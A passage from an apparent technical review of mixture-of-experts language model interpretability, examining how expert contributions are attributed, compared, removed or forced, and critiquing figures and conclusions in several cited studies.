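Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, a dense model. On average, the attribution differed from the exact direct effect by 49 per cent of the effect's typical size. After they replaced the normalization with a linear step and briefly retrained the model, the difference was zero. The error for expert writes could be larger or smaller, because it depends on how much each write changes the length of the final state.

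The problem may be milder for rankings. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), also about attention heads, treats the rescaling as roughly constant across heads at one position, which would leave their order unchanged. The same approximation should hold for experts whose writes are small compared with the state. The paper describes later layers as a more serious source of error. Direct logit attribution misses how later attention can amplify or cancel a write, and how a later feed-forward layer can turn a write with no visible effect on the answer into one that supports it.

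A token's logit can also rise without the token becoming more likely. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding (3, 1, 1, 1) or (6, 4, 4, 4) gives the same probabilities, although the second write raises the first token's logit twice as much. Comparing the token's attribution with a rival token's removes this problem.

### Gain in log-probability

Yu and Ananiadou's own score avoids the problem by reading out probabilities before and after the write:

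gain = log p(t | u + wᵢ) − log p(t | u)

Here p(t | u) is the probability that the logit lens assigns to token t in state u. The score depends on all competing tokens and on the state to which the expert adds its write. The same write produces a large gain when probability is spread across several tokens, and almost none when the correct token already has a probability of 0.99.

This dependence on the state makes the credit for experts in the same layer ambiguous. In the example, the two separate gains are +0.32 and −0.29, which add up to 0.02, while the layer's gain is 0.23. Adding the writes one after the other gives the right total, but the split depends on the order. Expert 1 gets 0.32 if its write comes first and 0.52 if it comes second.

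*IG-Lens* (2026) avoids this problem for whole layers by integrating gradients through the normalization and softmax, so that the credits of all layers add up exactly to the total change in probability. The same calculation, applied along the straight line from u to u + y, would also divide one layer's gain exactly among its experts.

The measure also shares the logit lens's weakness in early layers, and it misses contributions that only later layers use. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that contribute this way "query neurons" and needed a separate score for them, based on how strongly their output vectors activate the neurons that directly promote the answer.

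### Change in loss under ablation

Ablation removes the expert, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in prediction error:

change = loss without expert i − loss with expert i

This is the only one of the four measures that includes the response of later layers. But in a mixture-of-experts layer, "without expert i" can mean several things. In the example, deleting Expert 1's write and leaving Expert 2's gate weight unchanged raises the loss by 0.52. If Expert 2 takes over the full gate weight, the loss rises by 1.16. If the router replaces Expert 1 with Expert 3, the loss rises by 0.28.

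The last version is what happens when engineers permanently delete an expert. Under Mixtral's rule for gate weights, removing expert j and promoting expert r changes the layer's update by

aⱼ(y − Eⱼ) − aᵣ(y − Eᵣ)

where aⱼ and aᵣ are the exponentiated scores of the two experts divided by the sum of those of the new set. The damage depends on how far the removed expert's output was from the layer's total, and on what its replacement outputs. If all the experts gave the same output, the change would be zero, however large their writes. *RAZOR* (2026) therefore estimates the change from the original outputs and that of the promoted expert, and notes that the score in *REAP the Experts* uses only the size of the removed write.

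A small change in loss doesn't prove that the expert did nothing, because later layers may have made up for its absence.

### Log-probability gains in six models

In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended Yu and Ananiadou's score to mixture-of-experts models by multiplying each neuron's output by its expert's gate weight. They compared three mixture-of-experts models with three dense ones on 12 kinds of simple knowledge, such as the capital of a country or the colour of a fruit's flesh. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models gain more per layer and do their main processing earlier in the network.

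The table gives their totals for feed-forward and attention updates. The sum of the two is added here.

| Model | Layers | Feed-forward gain | Attention gain | Sum | Feed-forward gain per layer | Average depth of largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 32 | 5.16 | 4.03 | 9.19 | 0.161 | 77.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 6.49 | 4.14 | 10.63 | 0.203 | 84.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.74 | 2.96 | 9.70 | 0.211 | 83.2% |
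| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 7.36 | 3.18 | 10.54 | 0.307 | 84.8% |
| OLMoE | 16 | 4.98 | 4.40 | 9.38 | 0.311 | 84.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 6.79 | 3.03 | 9.82 | 0.212 | 83.3% |

The higher gain per layer comes largely from having fewer layers. Each gain starts from the state that the previous update produced, so for whole updates the gains add up to

log p(t | final state) − log p(t | token embedding)

The total depends on the model's starting point and final confidence, not directly on the number of layers. The sums in the table are close within each pair of related models, at 10.63 and 10.54 for the Qwen models and 9.70 and 9.82 for Mistral and Mixtral. Spreading a similar total over 24 layers instead of 32 raises the average by a third. Qwen1.5-MoE's advantage over Qwen1.5-7B is 51 per cent, so the number of layers accounts for most of it. The rest comes from feed-forward layers contributing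 a larger share of the gain relative to attention.

Mixtral and Mistral have the same number of layers and provide the closest comparison. Their gains per layer are 0.212 and 0.211. Mixtral may have started from Mistral's weights, as Li and colleagues also suspect, so some of this similarity could be inherited. Qwen-1.8B, the dense model from which Qwen built Qwen1.5-MoE, would have been a better control for that model. The claimed advantage also varies within the paper, from 31 per cent in the abstract to 37 per cent in the introduction and 51 per cent in the table.

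The reported figures don't support the claim about depth either. Llama-7B, a dense model, has its largest gain earlier than any of the mixture-of-experts models. Li and colleagues list Qwen1.5-7B's peak at 90.2 per cent of depth, but the layer they give, 27.08 of 32, is at 84.6 per cent. With that correction, five of the six models peak between 83 and 85 per cent.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, the gains rise sharply with depth. Layers 1 to 13 contribute 6.1 per cent of the feed-forward gain, layers 14 to 19 contribute 43.5 per cent, and the last five contribute 50.4 per cent. Li and colleagues interpret this as early extraction of basic features, followed by screening of experts and then refinement. The gains alone can't establish these roles, because a layer that extracts features for later use would score close to zero, and so would a layer that does nothing. The paper also gives a gain of 1.45 per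 layer for the last five layers, which would add up to nearly the model's whole feed-forward gain, but the percentages imply about 0.74 per layer.

### Shared experts and the top routed expert

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen1.5-MoE with only some of its experts. They measured how often the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

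| Experts that run | Answer in top ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Top routed expert only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shared expert only | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shared + second routed expert | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shared + top routed expert | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Shared + top two | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Shared + top four (normal) | 0.85 | 0.63 |

(Li and colleagues count the model's four shared experts as one large expert. It has 5,632 neurons, as many as the four routed experts that run for a token.)

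The most informative comparison is between the top and second experts, because both versions run the same number of neurons. The top expert restores nearly all of the performance and the second almost none, so the router's first choice matters a great deal. However, part of the gap may come from the second expert's smaller gate weight and from errors in each layer building up across the model.

From these results, Li and colleagues derive a "basic-refinement" framework, in which shared experts handle general tasks such as recognizing a country and routed experts supply details such as its capital. But the table only shows that the model needs both. Demonstrating this division of labour would require a test in which removing the shared expert damages recognition and removing the routed experts damages the details. About 75 of the 100 highest-scoring neurons belonged to shared experts, while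 neuron counts alone would predict half. This shows that shared experts contribute directly to answers, which fits poorly with a purely preparatory role.

The number of experts needed differs between models. Mixtral, which has no shared experts, had the answer in its top ten 86 per cent of the time with one expert, compared with 90 per cent normally. OLMoE had it there 15 to 19 per cent of the time with one expert and needed three to reach 81 per cent. One Mixtral expert has 14 times as many neurons as one OLMoE expert, so using one expert involves very different amounts of computation in the two models.

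For each kind of knowledge, Li and colleagues then blocked the experts that contained most of the 100 highest-scoring neurons. The abstract reports a 76 per cent drop for OLMoE on geographic questions, but the detailed results don't show one. With ten experts blocked, OLMoE's mean reciprocal rank for capital cities fell from 1.0 to 0.76, a smaller loss than Qwen1.5-MoE's fall from 0.71 to 0.40. Averaged over all 12 kinds of knowledge, OLMoE was less robust, falling from 0.68 to 0.51 while Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's robustness to its shared experts and greater depth. Mixtral has no shared experts and fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, so shared experts can't be necessary for this robustness.

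They also suppressed a single attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE, which cut the average gate weight of the top four experts by 54 per cent and the mean reciprocal rank by 29 per cent. Forcing one expert to run brought performance back to 85 per cent of normal, recovering about half of the loss. This supports their claim that attention steers routing, at least for this head. They describe another route from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, which is impossible in a single pass through the model because later layers can't affect earlier ones.

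### When the state hides the writes

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, argue that one expert per layer is nearly enough and that the other selected experts contribute very little. In DeepSeekMoE, they added the top expert's write to the state after attention, and separately added the writes of all six selected experts to the same state. The cosine similarity of the two results was as high as 0.95 in some layers.

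Both sides of this comparison contain the same state, which inflates the similarity. Suppose the state r has length 10, and two writes a and b have length 1 and are perpendicular to r and to each other. The writes have a cosine of 0, but

cos(r + a, r + b) = 100 / 101 = 0.99

Adding a long shared vector to almost any two writes gives them a high cosine similarity. Even if b points exactly opposite to a, the cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98.

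A useful control would leave the experts out of one side of the comparison. With the same state and six perpendicular writes of length 1, the cosine between the state plus one write and the state plus all six is 0.976. If the first side is the state alone, the cosine is still 0.971. Without the state, the cosine between one write and the sum of all six is 0.41, which shows that one expert supplies only part of the update.

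The reported values suggest that the other experts matter. The highest reported cosine, 0.95, corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so even in that case the two states differ by at least 31 per cent of the length of the six-expert state, which is a large difference for a single layer.

*MoE Lens* has the same problem. It applies the logit lens to the state plus the top expert's output and finds nearly the same predicted tokens as for the full layer, but the state alone might already give those predictions. Its stronger evidence is that perplexity rose by only 5 per cent when one routed expert ran instead of six. However, DeepSeekMoE's two shared experts still ran, and Li and colleagues found that a shared expert and the top routed expert were also enough for most of Qwen1.5-MoE's answers. OLMoE performed poorly with one expert, so this doesn't extend to every design.

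Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, compared updates without the state. They studied models made by combining the weights of several specialized models, which often changes which experts run for a token. Using the same state and the same experts, they computed the update once with the merged model's expert choices and once with the specialized model's. The experts dropped and the experts that replaced them had nearly perpendicular outputs, with an average cosine of 0.04 to 0.10 even for the most similar pair, but the two complete updates had an average cosine of 0.90 to 0.98.

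Most of that similarity comes from experts that appear in both sets. If eight perpendicular writes have equal length and one is replaced, the old and new updates have a cosine of 0.875. Wang, Gu and colleagues controlled for this with random sets that had the same overlap and gate weight values. The actual updates were more similar than the random ones by 0.11 to 0.15. Since the swapped experts were not close substitutes, the difference probably comes more from the lengths of their outputs or from which experts received the large gate weights. Cosine also ignores the update's overall length, so a high value doesn't guarantee the same effect on later layers.

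### Comparing experts on the same tokens

For a single token, the similarity that Omi and colleagues measured by running all experts on the same input is

similarity = 2 / (N(N − 1)) Σ cos(Eᵢ(n), Eⱼ(n)), summed over pairs i < j

Gate weights don't affect cosine similarity, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. Even if 16 of 32 experts wrote identical vectors and the rest wrote vectors perpendicular to those and to each other, the average pairwise similarity would be only 0.24. The distribution of similarities, or each expert's highest similarity to another expert, would show duplicates that are hard to detect from the average.

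Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the same approach earlier, in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, on Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1. They first ran each model normally and saved the state entering each layer. Then they gave that state to every expert in the layer, including those the router hadn't selected. Because the states had already been saved, the extra experts couldn't affect the inputs to later layers.

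Mixtral's experts became less similar with depth until the last two layers, where many pairs had a cosine above 0.8. Most of DeepSeekMoE's pairs were close to perpendicular, but similarity again rose sharply in the last layer. Grok-1's experts gave similar outputs for every token tested, although their weights were almost perpendicular. Comparing weights therefore can't always replace comparing outputs, because two networks can compute much the same function with different weights, for example if their neurons are in a different order.

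Lo and colleagues also compared output lengths with the router's choices. In Mixtral, the two selected experts usually had the longest outputs of the eight. The link was weaker in DeepSeekMoE, and they found none in Grok-1. The link fits the coupling that Ahrac and colleagues traced to training, in which an expert's input weights come to match the states it receives. Because gate weight and output length often rise together in Mixtral, the gate weight alone gives a reasonable ranking of writes there, but it isn't a safe guide in Grok-1.

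### Redundancy in different layers

Lo and colleagues suggested putting more experts in deep layers and fewer in the last one, since experts differ most just before the last layer. They tested a related prediction by training six models with 24 layers. One had experts in every layer, and each of the others had an ordinary feed-forward network in one layer instead. Average performance got worse as this ordinary layer moved deeper, but improved slightly when it was the last layer.

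Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Global Perspective Help Prune Sparse MoEs Elegantly?*, found nearly the opposite trend. In Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeekMoE, experts in early layers were generally less redundant than those in late layers, with some exceptions in between. The two studies agree only about DeepSeekMoE's last layer, where both found unusually high redundancy.

The difference may come from how they measured similarity. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues allow several measures, including centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two experts match in the way they arrange a set of tokens. Suppose one expert outputs (x, y) for each token and another outputs (−y, x), the same vector turned by 90 degrees. Their centered kernel alignment is 1, but their cosine similarity is 0 for every token. The two experts distinguish the same tokens but write in different directions,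 so later layers receive different information. Cosine similarity is therefore the better measure for comparing writes to the residual stream.

Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues also rescale redundancy so that each model's least redundant layer scores 0 and its most redundant layer scores 1. A model whose similarities run from 0.01 to 0.02 would look the same as one whose similarities run from 0.1 to 0.9. Their plots therefore show only how redundant each layer is relative to the others in the same model.

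Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, measured redundancy across a whole layer at once. They ran all experts on all tokens of a sample, averaged each expert's output, and calculated how many independent directions these averages effectively occupy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the averages' total squared length that lies along their j-th main direction. This rank and two related measures never exceeded 63 to 65 per cent of the number of experts in any layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Qwen3-30B-A3B.

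Such a figure can come from averages of unequal length that don't overlap in direction, so it doesn't mean that a third of the experts are duplicates. If 64 experts had perpendicular averages, but half of those averages were only 0.3 times as long as the others, the effective rank would be about 43, or 66 per cent of the maximum. Averaging also removes most of what an expert does, since an expert that writes different vectors for different tokens could have a mean close to zero.

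Behavioural evidence is similarly ambiguous. In the deeper half of Qwen3-30B-A3B, replacing one layer's router with random expert choices reduced accuracy only slightly. *UniPool* (2026) takes this as a sign that the experts there are only weakly differentiated, but the model might also tolerate a poor update in one layer because the rest of the state is intact.

### Whether to run experts that the router did not select

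All of these comparisons between experts include many outputs that the model never uses. In the models of Omi and colleagues, four of 32 experts run for each token. Of the 496 possible pairs of experts, both experts run in six (1.2 per cent) and neither runs in 378 (76 per cent).

Experts learn only from the tokens they process, so an unselected expert's response is an extrapolation, and nothing in training rewards it for being useful or different. Two unrelated random vectors with 2,048 coordinates typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so experts that respond arbitrarily to unfamiliar inputs would look very diverse. The low averages that Omi and colleagues found could partly reflect this. Unfamiliar states could also cause all the experts to give a common default output, which would understate their diversity.

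Leaving out unselected experts creates other problems. In Mixtral, each token would allow only one of the 28 possible pairwise comparisons, and some pairs of experts might rarely run together. Each pair would also be compared only on tokens for which the router gave both experts high scores. Lo and colleagues found that selected experts tend to have more similar outputs than the others, especially in Mixtral, so these comparisons would overstate how similar the layer's experts are overall.

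The choice of tokens depends on the purpose of the analysis. To describe how the model divides its normal work, researchers should count only writes that reach the residual stream and weight averages accordingly. To predict the effect of removing an expert, they need the output of the unselected expert that would replace it. It would help if studies reported similarities separately for pairs in which both experts ran, only one ran, or neither ran.

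Comparing the experts ranked k and k + 1 is particularly useful. The expert ranked k + 1 just missed selection, so it has probably trained on similar states, and its output is less likely to be an arbitrary extrapolation. The difference between the two outputs also affects how much the layer's update jumps when the experts swap ranks. Dividing the size of that jump by the length of the whole update would let researchers compare it across models and see whether the jumps caused by top-k routing matter in practice.

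## What changes when experts are removed or forced

Attribution measures what an expert wrote to the residual stream while the model ran normally. To find out whether the output depended on that expert, researchers have to intervene. They can remove an expert and see whether the model still performs well without it, or force one to run and see whether the prediction changes.

### Removing one expert for one token

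In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese tested whether common routing statistics can predict the effect of removing an expert. Engineers use such statistics to choose which experts to delete from a trained model. They tested four statistics, each averaged over a whole text: how often an expert runs, how large its output is, how much its output varies, and its mean gate weight when it runs. They tested each statistic on five layers in each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

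For each combination, they took 200 tokens of Wikipedia text. At each token, they ranked the routed experts that were running, set the output of the highest-ranked one to zero, and measured the rise in the error on the next token. Then they did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic is a good guide, removing the higher-ranked expert should do more damage. They expressed the result as

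d = mean(Δ_high − Δ_low) / standard deviation(Δ_high − Δ_low)

where each Δ is the rise in error from one removal. A d of 0.2 means that the average gap is a fifth of its typical variation from token to token. All 60 values were below 0.23, and none passed their significance tests after correction for the number of comparisons. They then ranked the experts by their gate weight at the token itself, which did predict the damage in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231), but in no other layer of any model.

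A consistent rule would accept both results or reject both, because both miss their thresholds on the same test. In Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, the variation of an expert's output gave a d of 0.222, but Engmann and colleagues dismissed this as noise because a second test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, gave a p-value of 0.036. On that test, the gate weight result in OLMoE had a p-value of 0.019, which also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01.

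200 tokens are also too few to detect a small effect in a single combination. The size of an expert's output had a positive d in 14 of its 15 combinations, with an average of 0.065. If the combinations were independent and output size carried no information, at least 14 of the 15 would share a sign only about once in a thousand times. The statistics therefore seem to contain a little information about which active expert matters for a token, but far too little to be useful.

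This test compares only experts that are active at the same token, so it doesn't measure how often each expert runs. Deleting an expert that is vital for a few tokens may do little harm overall. The rule for selecting experts matters when engineers delete a large share of them, although Engmann and colleagues suggest that pruning (permanently deleting parts of a model) succeeds because early layers are so redundant that almost any rule works. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) removed half the experts from every OLMoE layer and let the router choose from the rest. Average accuracy on nine tests fell from 66.8 per cent to 51.5 per cent when they selected experts by frequency and output variation together, and to 43.9 per cent when they used frequency alone. Guessing would give about 40.5 per cent.

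### How much a single layer can lose

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from one OLMoE layer, starting with those that had the largest gate weights. The table shows the average rise in error at 500 tokens, in nats (natural-log units).

| Layer | One of eight removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
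| 7 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

A rise in loss of 0.083 nats increases perplexity by about 9 per cent, and a rise of 0.431 nats by 54 per cent. Most tokens are hardly affected, even in the last layer, where the median rise with seven experts removed was below 0.02 nats. But for one token in 20, the rise there was at least 2.63 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell to a fourteenth or less of its original value. In the other layers, the corresponding threshold was at most 0.71 nats, which roughly halves the probability. Removing most of an early layer's active experts therefore has little effect on a typical token, but some tokens are affected more.

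The size of the writes helps explain the difference, since displacement grows 41-fold from OLMoE's first layer to its last. Size also explains how early experts can be both dissimilar and dispensable. Suppose two early experts write perpendicular vectors of length 0.01 to a state of length 1. Swapping one for the other moves the state by 0.014, which turns it by less than one degree. If two late experts instead write vectors of length 0.5 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, swapping them moves the state by 0.22, about 16 times as far, even though they look far more interchangeable by cosine similarity.

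Displacement size isn't the whole explanation, because displacement also grew about 40-fold in Qwen1.5-MoE, where gate weight didn't predict the damage in the last layer. The displacements are also absolute lengths, so if the state itself grows with depth, the relative change grows by less than the factor of 41.

The experiment also underestimates the effect of early experts, because it measures the error only at the token where the expert was removed. Attention in higher layers can carry an early expert's output to later tokens, and the experiment misses any error there. No attention follows the last layer's experts, so the experiment measures the full error from removing them.

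Removing a few early experts can severely damage a model. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each from layers 1, 2 and 3. Perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4 per cent. Removing randomly chosen experts instead had almost no effect. These "super experts" write a few extremely large values into the state of certain tokens, which then act as attention sinks, positions that draw a large share of attention whatever they contain. Removing the super experts collapses these sinks and disrupts attention throughout the model.

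DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two super experts, in layers 3 and 4, which Engmann and colleagues did not test. Ali and colleagues found that removing both left average accuracy 8.9 points lower than removing two other experts from the same layers. The router uses one of them so rarely that pruning the least-used experts deleted it. In OLMoE, removing the closest candidate for a super expert changed accuracy by 0.2 points, so OLMoE's tolerance of removals in early layers may not extend to other models.

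### Why restricting every layer can be so much worse

In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) disabled the least active half of the experts in every layer at once. In an instruction-tuned version of OLMoE, doing this without replacing the disabled experts or changing the other gate weights raised perplexity from 10.9 to 799, a 4.3-nat increase in loss per token.

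This is more than the sum of the damage to separate layers. Suppose that each of layers 0 to 9 cost 0.083 nats, the highest value in the table for those layers, and that each of layers 10 to 15 cost as much as the last one. The total would be

10 × 0.083 + 6 × 0.431 = 3.4 nats

even with seven of eight experts missing, while Cheng and colleagues probably removed no more than about half of a typical token's experts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the model, but it suggests that the losses compound.

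A simple model shows why. Let e be the displacement of the state from its normal value, and suppose that each intact layer corrects a fraction c of any displacement it receives, while removing experts adds a new displacement d:

e_next = (1 − c) e + d

Suppose a model has 16 layers, removing one layer's experts displaces the residual stream by d = 1, and each later layer corrects a fraction c = 0.1 of the displacement it receives. Removing experts from the first layer alone then leaves a displacement of 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 at the end. Removing them from every layer leaves about 8.1 (40 times as much) if all the displacements point the same way, and about 2.3 (11 times as much) if they are perpendicular. Layers without their experts may also correct less than intact ones. When experts are missing for every token, attention also draws on damaged states at earlier positions, and later routers may select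 different experts.

Part of the damage from removing experts can come from how the remaining gate weights are scaled, rather than from the loss of the experts themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that perplexity in DeepSeek-V2-Lite rose from 9.0 to 17.2 when they disabled half the experts and left the remaining gate weights unchanged. With the same experts disabled, it rose to 258,622 when they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. The model was trained with gate weights that sum to less than 1, so rescaling makes the experts' updates too large relative to the residual stream.

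Models trained with gates that do add up to 1 have a milder version of this problem. If such a model runs four experts instead of eight and rescales their gates to add up to 1, each of the four gets more weight than it would with all eight running. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that halving the active experts in a model with 35 billion parameters lowered its MMLU score by 4.65 points. Dividing the gates by the total for a larger set of experts reduced the drop to 0.35 points.

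Restricting every layer is not always harmful, however. In *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) kept only the top two thirds of each token's selected experts in nine models, which retained 98.8 per cent of their original performance on average. This rule keeps each token's highest-ranked experts, whereas disabling a fixed half of the experts removes the highest-ranked expert for some tokens.

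Stronger restrictions can make performance collapse suddenly. With three of its eight experts per token, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 73.6 per cent of its score on mathematics and code, but with two it kept only 13.5 per cent. With two experts, it still kept 60.4 per cent of its score on short knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to long answers, in which each generated token becomes part of the context, so errors can affect later tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, the score on mathematics and code fell from 96.3 per cent of normal with two of its four experts to 6.0 per cent with one.

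### Early and late layers in a larger model

Removing experts doesn't always do the most damage in late layers. Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers of 256 experts and runs eight per layer for each token. They blocked the 40 per cent of experts with the smallest weights in one region of the model and let the router choose from the rest. They then counted how many of the model's outputs on 100 code translation tasks matched or closely resembled those of the intact model.

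| Blocked region | Layers | Outputs preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0–9 | 64 of 100 |
| Middle | 10–29 | 67 of 100 |
| Late | 30–39 | 80 of 100 |

The early and late regions each lost about 1,020 experts, so that comparison is fair. The middle region has twice as many layers and lost twice as many experts, which suggests that each middle layer is less fragile than an early one. Sharma and colleagues found that blocking 30 per cent of experts in every layer preserved only 150 of 300 outputs, while their five best late-only schemes preserved 249 to 255. But the late-only schemes blocked at most 1,145 experts and the all-layer scheme blocked 3,040, so this gap isn't due to depth alone.

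The last layer showed no special sensitivity to blocking. Leaving it intact and blocking slightly more experts in the nine layers below preserved 247 of 300 outputs, compared with 249 when blocking was spread equally across all ten layers.

These results are compatible with OLMoE's sensitive last layer because the interventions differ. Engmann and colleagues deleted the active experts with the largest gate weights and didn't replace them, while Sharma and colleagues blocked experts with small weights and let others fill the slots. A layer can depend on receiving a large write and still tolerate a change in which expert supplies it. In Qwen3.6, the average gap between the router's top two gate weights falls from about 0.024 at layer 20 to 0.006 at layer 37, so a substitute may do nearly as well in the late layers.

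Sharma and colleagues also let the model generate whole answers, so early changes could affect later tokens and pass through many more layers. However, they tested only one task with one run per setting, and their scoring penalized some acceptable rewrites. The two models also differ in other ways, so it is unclear whether early or late layers are generally more sensitive.

### Forcing a token onto another expert path

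Removal can't show what an expert would do where it doesn't normally run. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested this by forcing tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto chosen expert paths. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "faith" through the model and found the expert that most often ranked first in each layer. While the model generated text, they added a constant b to that expert's router score:

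new score = s + b

The router still chose the other seven experts. For comparison, they applied the same constant to a random expert in each layer.

Their clearest result concerns the colon, which follows one path in a clock time and another in a Python type annotation. Forcing an annotation's colon, and the text generated after it, onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the output from 0.087 to 0.792. Forcing a random path gave 0.018. The model mostly wrote strings such as "188108824081" rather than valid times, so the path promoted digits without reproducing the format of a time. The effect persisted after the forcing stopped, since forcing only the first four of 12 generated tokens still gave a digit share of 0.60. This is probably because digits in the context make more digits likely.

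For religion, Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese words and tested it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words were 7.1 times as probable as with a random path, and those on a second list, which they had not used to build the path, were 12.4 times as probable. Because the Chinese and English words share no tokens, the path can't have raised these probabilities just by repeating its source words.

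However, the generated text hardly changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that one religion word, unlike a digit, doesn't make others likely to follow. The low probability of religion words may be enough to explain the result. It rose from 0.12 to only 0.83 per cent, and at that rate about 15 per cent of 20-token passages would contain a religion word. In a comparable setting, forcing the clock-time path gave its target tokens a probability of 46 per cent.

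The method also changes how much weight the chosen expert gets. Adding 8 to an expert's score multiplies its gate weight, relative to the other selected experts, by e⁸ ≈ 2,981, so an expert that would have had 0.8 per cent of the weight gets 96 per cent. The forced experts had an average gate weight of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that the router ranks first without forcing.

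To separate the two effects, Athmaram and colleagues forced the religion experts to run at fixed gate weights, which the model then rescaled to somewhat higher values. At 0.42, religion words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, though the increase on the second word list was not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, the effect disappeared. Neither random experts nor experts matched for frequency or output length had this effect at any weight. The choice of expert therefore matters, but only with a large gate weight, and even 0.42 is unusual for religion experts in 16 consecutive layers when the model processes a neutral sentence.

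A path's label also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Of nine concepts tested, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and the other six showed no reliable effect. Forcing the nature path made religion words more likely and nature words less likely.

The effect was much weaker in three other models. The table shows how many of six concepts had their own path, and how likely religion words were compared with a random path.

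| Model | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 of 6 | 0.2 |

The table doesn't support Athmaram and colleagues' conclusion that a concept can be steered only if it has its own path. In OLMoE, every concept has its own path, but forcing the religion path has little effect. Qwen1.5-MoE has the fewest separate paths and the second-largest effect.

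OLMoE responds weakly partly because the added constant raises the total of its gate weights from about 0.4 to 0.98. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its normal value, forcing the clock-time path raised the digit share from 0.04 to 0.28, though only four of 40 outputs began with a valid time. Religion words still didn't become more likely than in the unmodified model.

### Replaceable experts can have distinct functions

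For a given set of tokens and a given rule for filling its slot, an expert is replaceable if removing it barely raises the error on those tokens. It has no distinct function if other experts compute the same thing from the same states. An expert without a distinct function should be replaceable if the router sends its tokens to one of those other experts. But an expert can also be replaceable because it added little to the residual stream, the other selected experts were sufficient, or later layers compensated for its removal.

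In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Athmaram and colleagues removed a religion expert that the router had selected naturally on prompts about religion. The probability of religion words fell by only 0.09 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, well within the margin of error. The forcing experiments suggest that these experts promote religion words when they have enough weight, but no single one seems necessary. Athmaram and colleagues did not test whether the whole path is necessary.

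Ali and colleagues looked directly for equivalent experts. For each of 832 experts removed from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, half the total, they tried to predict its output from that of a surviving expert in the same layer, rescaling and shifting each coordinate for the best fit. They counted a prediction as successful if the survivor explained at least 40 per cent of the variation in the removed expert's output, and only three met that standard. For a typical removed expert, the best survivor explained 0.3 per cent. The method found all 24 rescaled copies that they had planted to test it.

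Even so, removing a largely overlapping half of the experts lowered average accuracy on the nine tests only from 67.2 to 61.2 per cent, and removing a quarter lowered it to 65.7. The model evidently kept most of its accuracy without close substitutes for the missing experts.

How replaceable experts are also depends on the task. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts with their average outputs, three models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65 per cent of their scores on school mathematics and at most 17 per cent on code. When mathematics problems were used to decide which experts to remove, however, OLMoE scored 44.3 per cent on school mathematics with half its experts gone, compared with 45.5 per cent when intact. The router chose among the remaining experts. Different tasks therefore depend on different sets of experts, which is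 evidence of specialization even though each set contains many experts.

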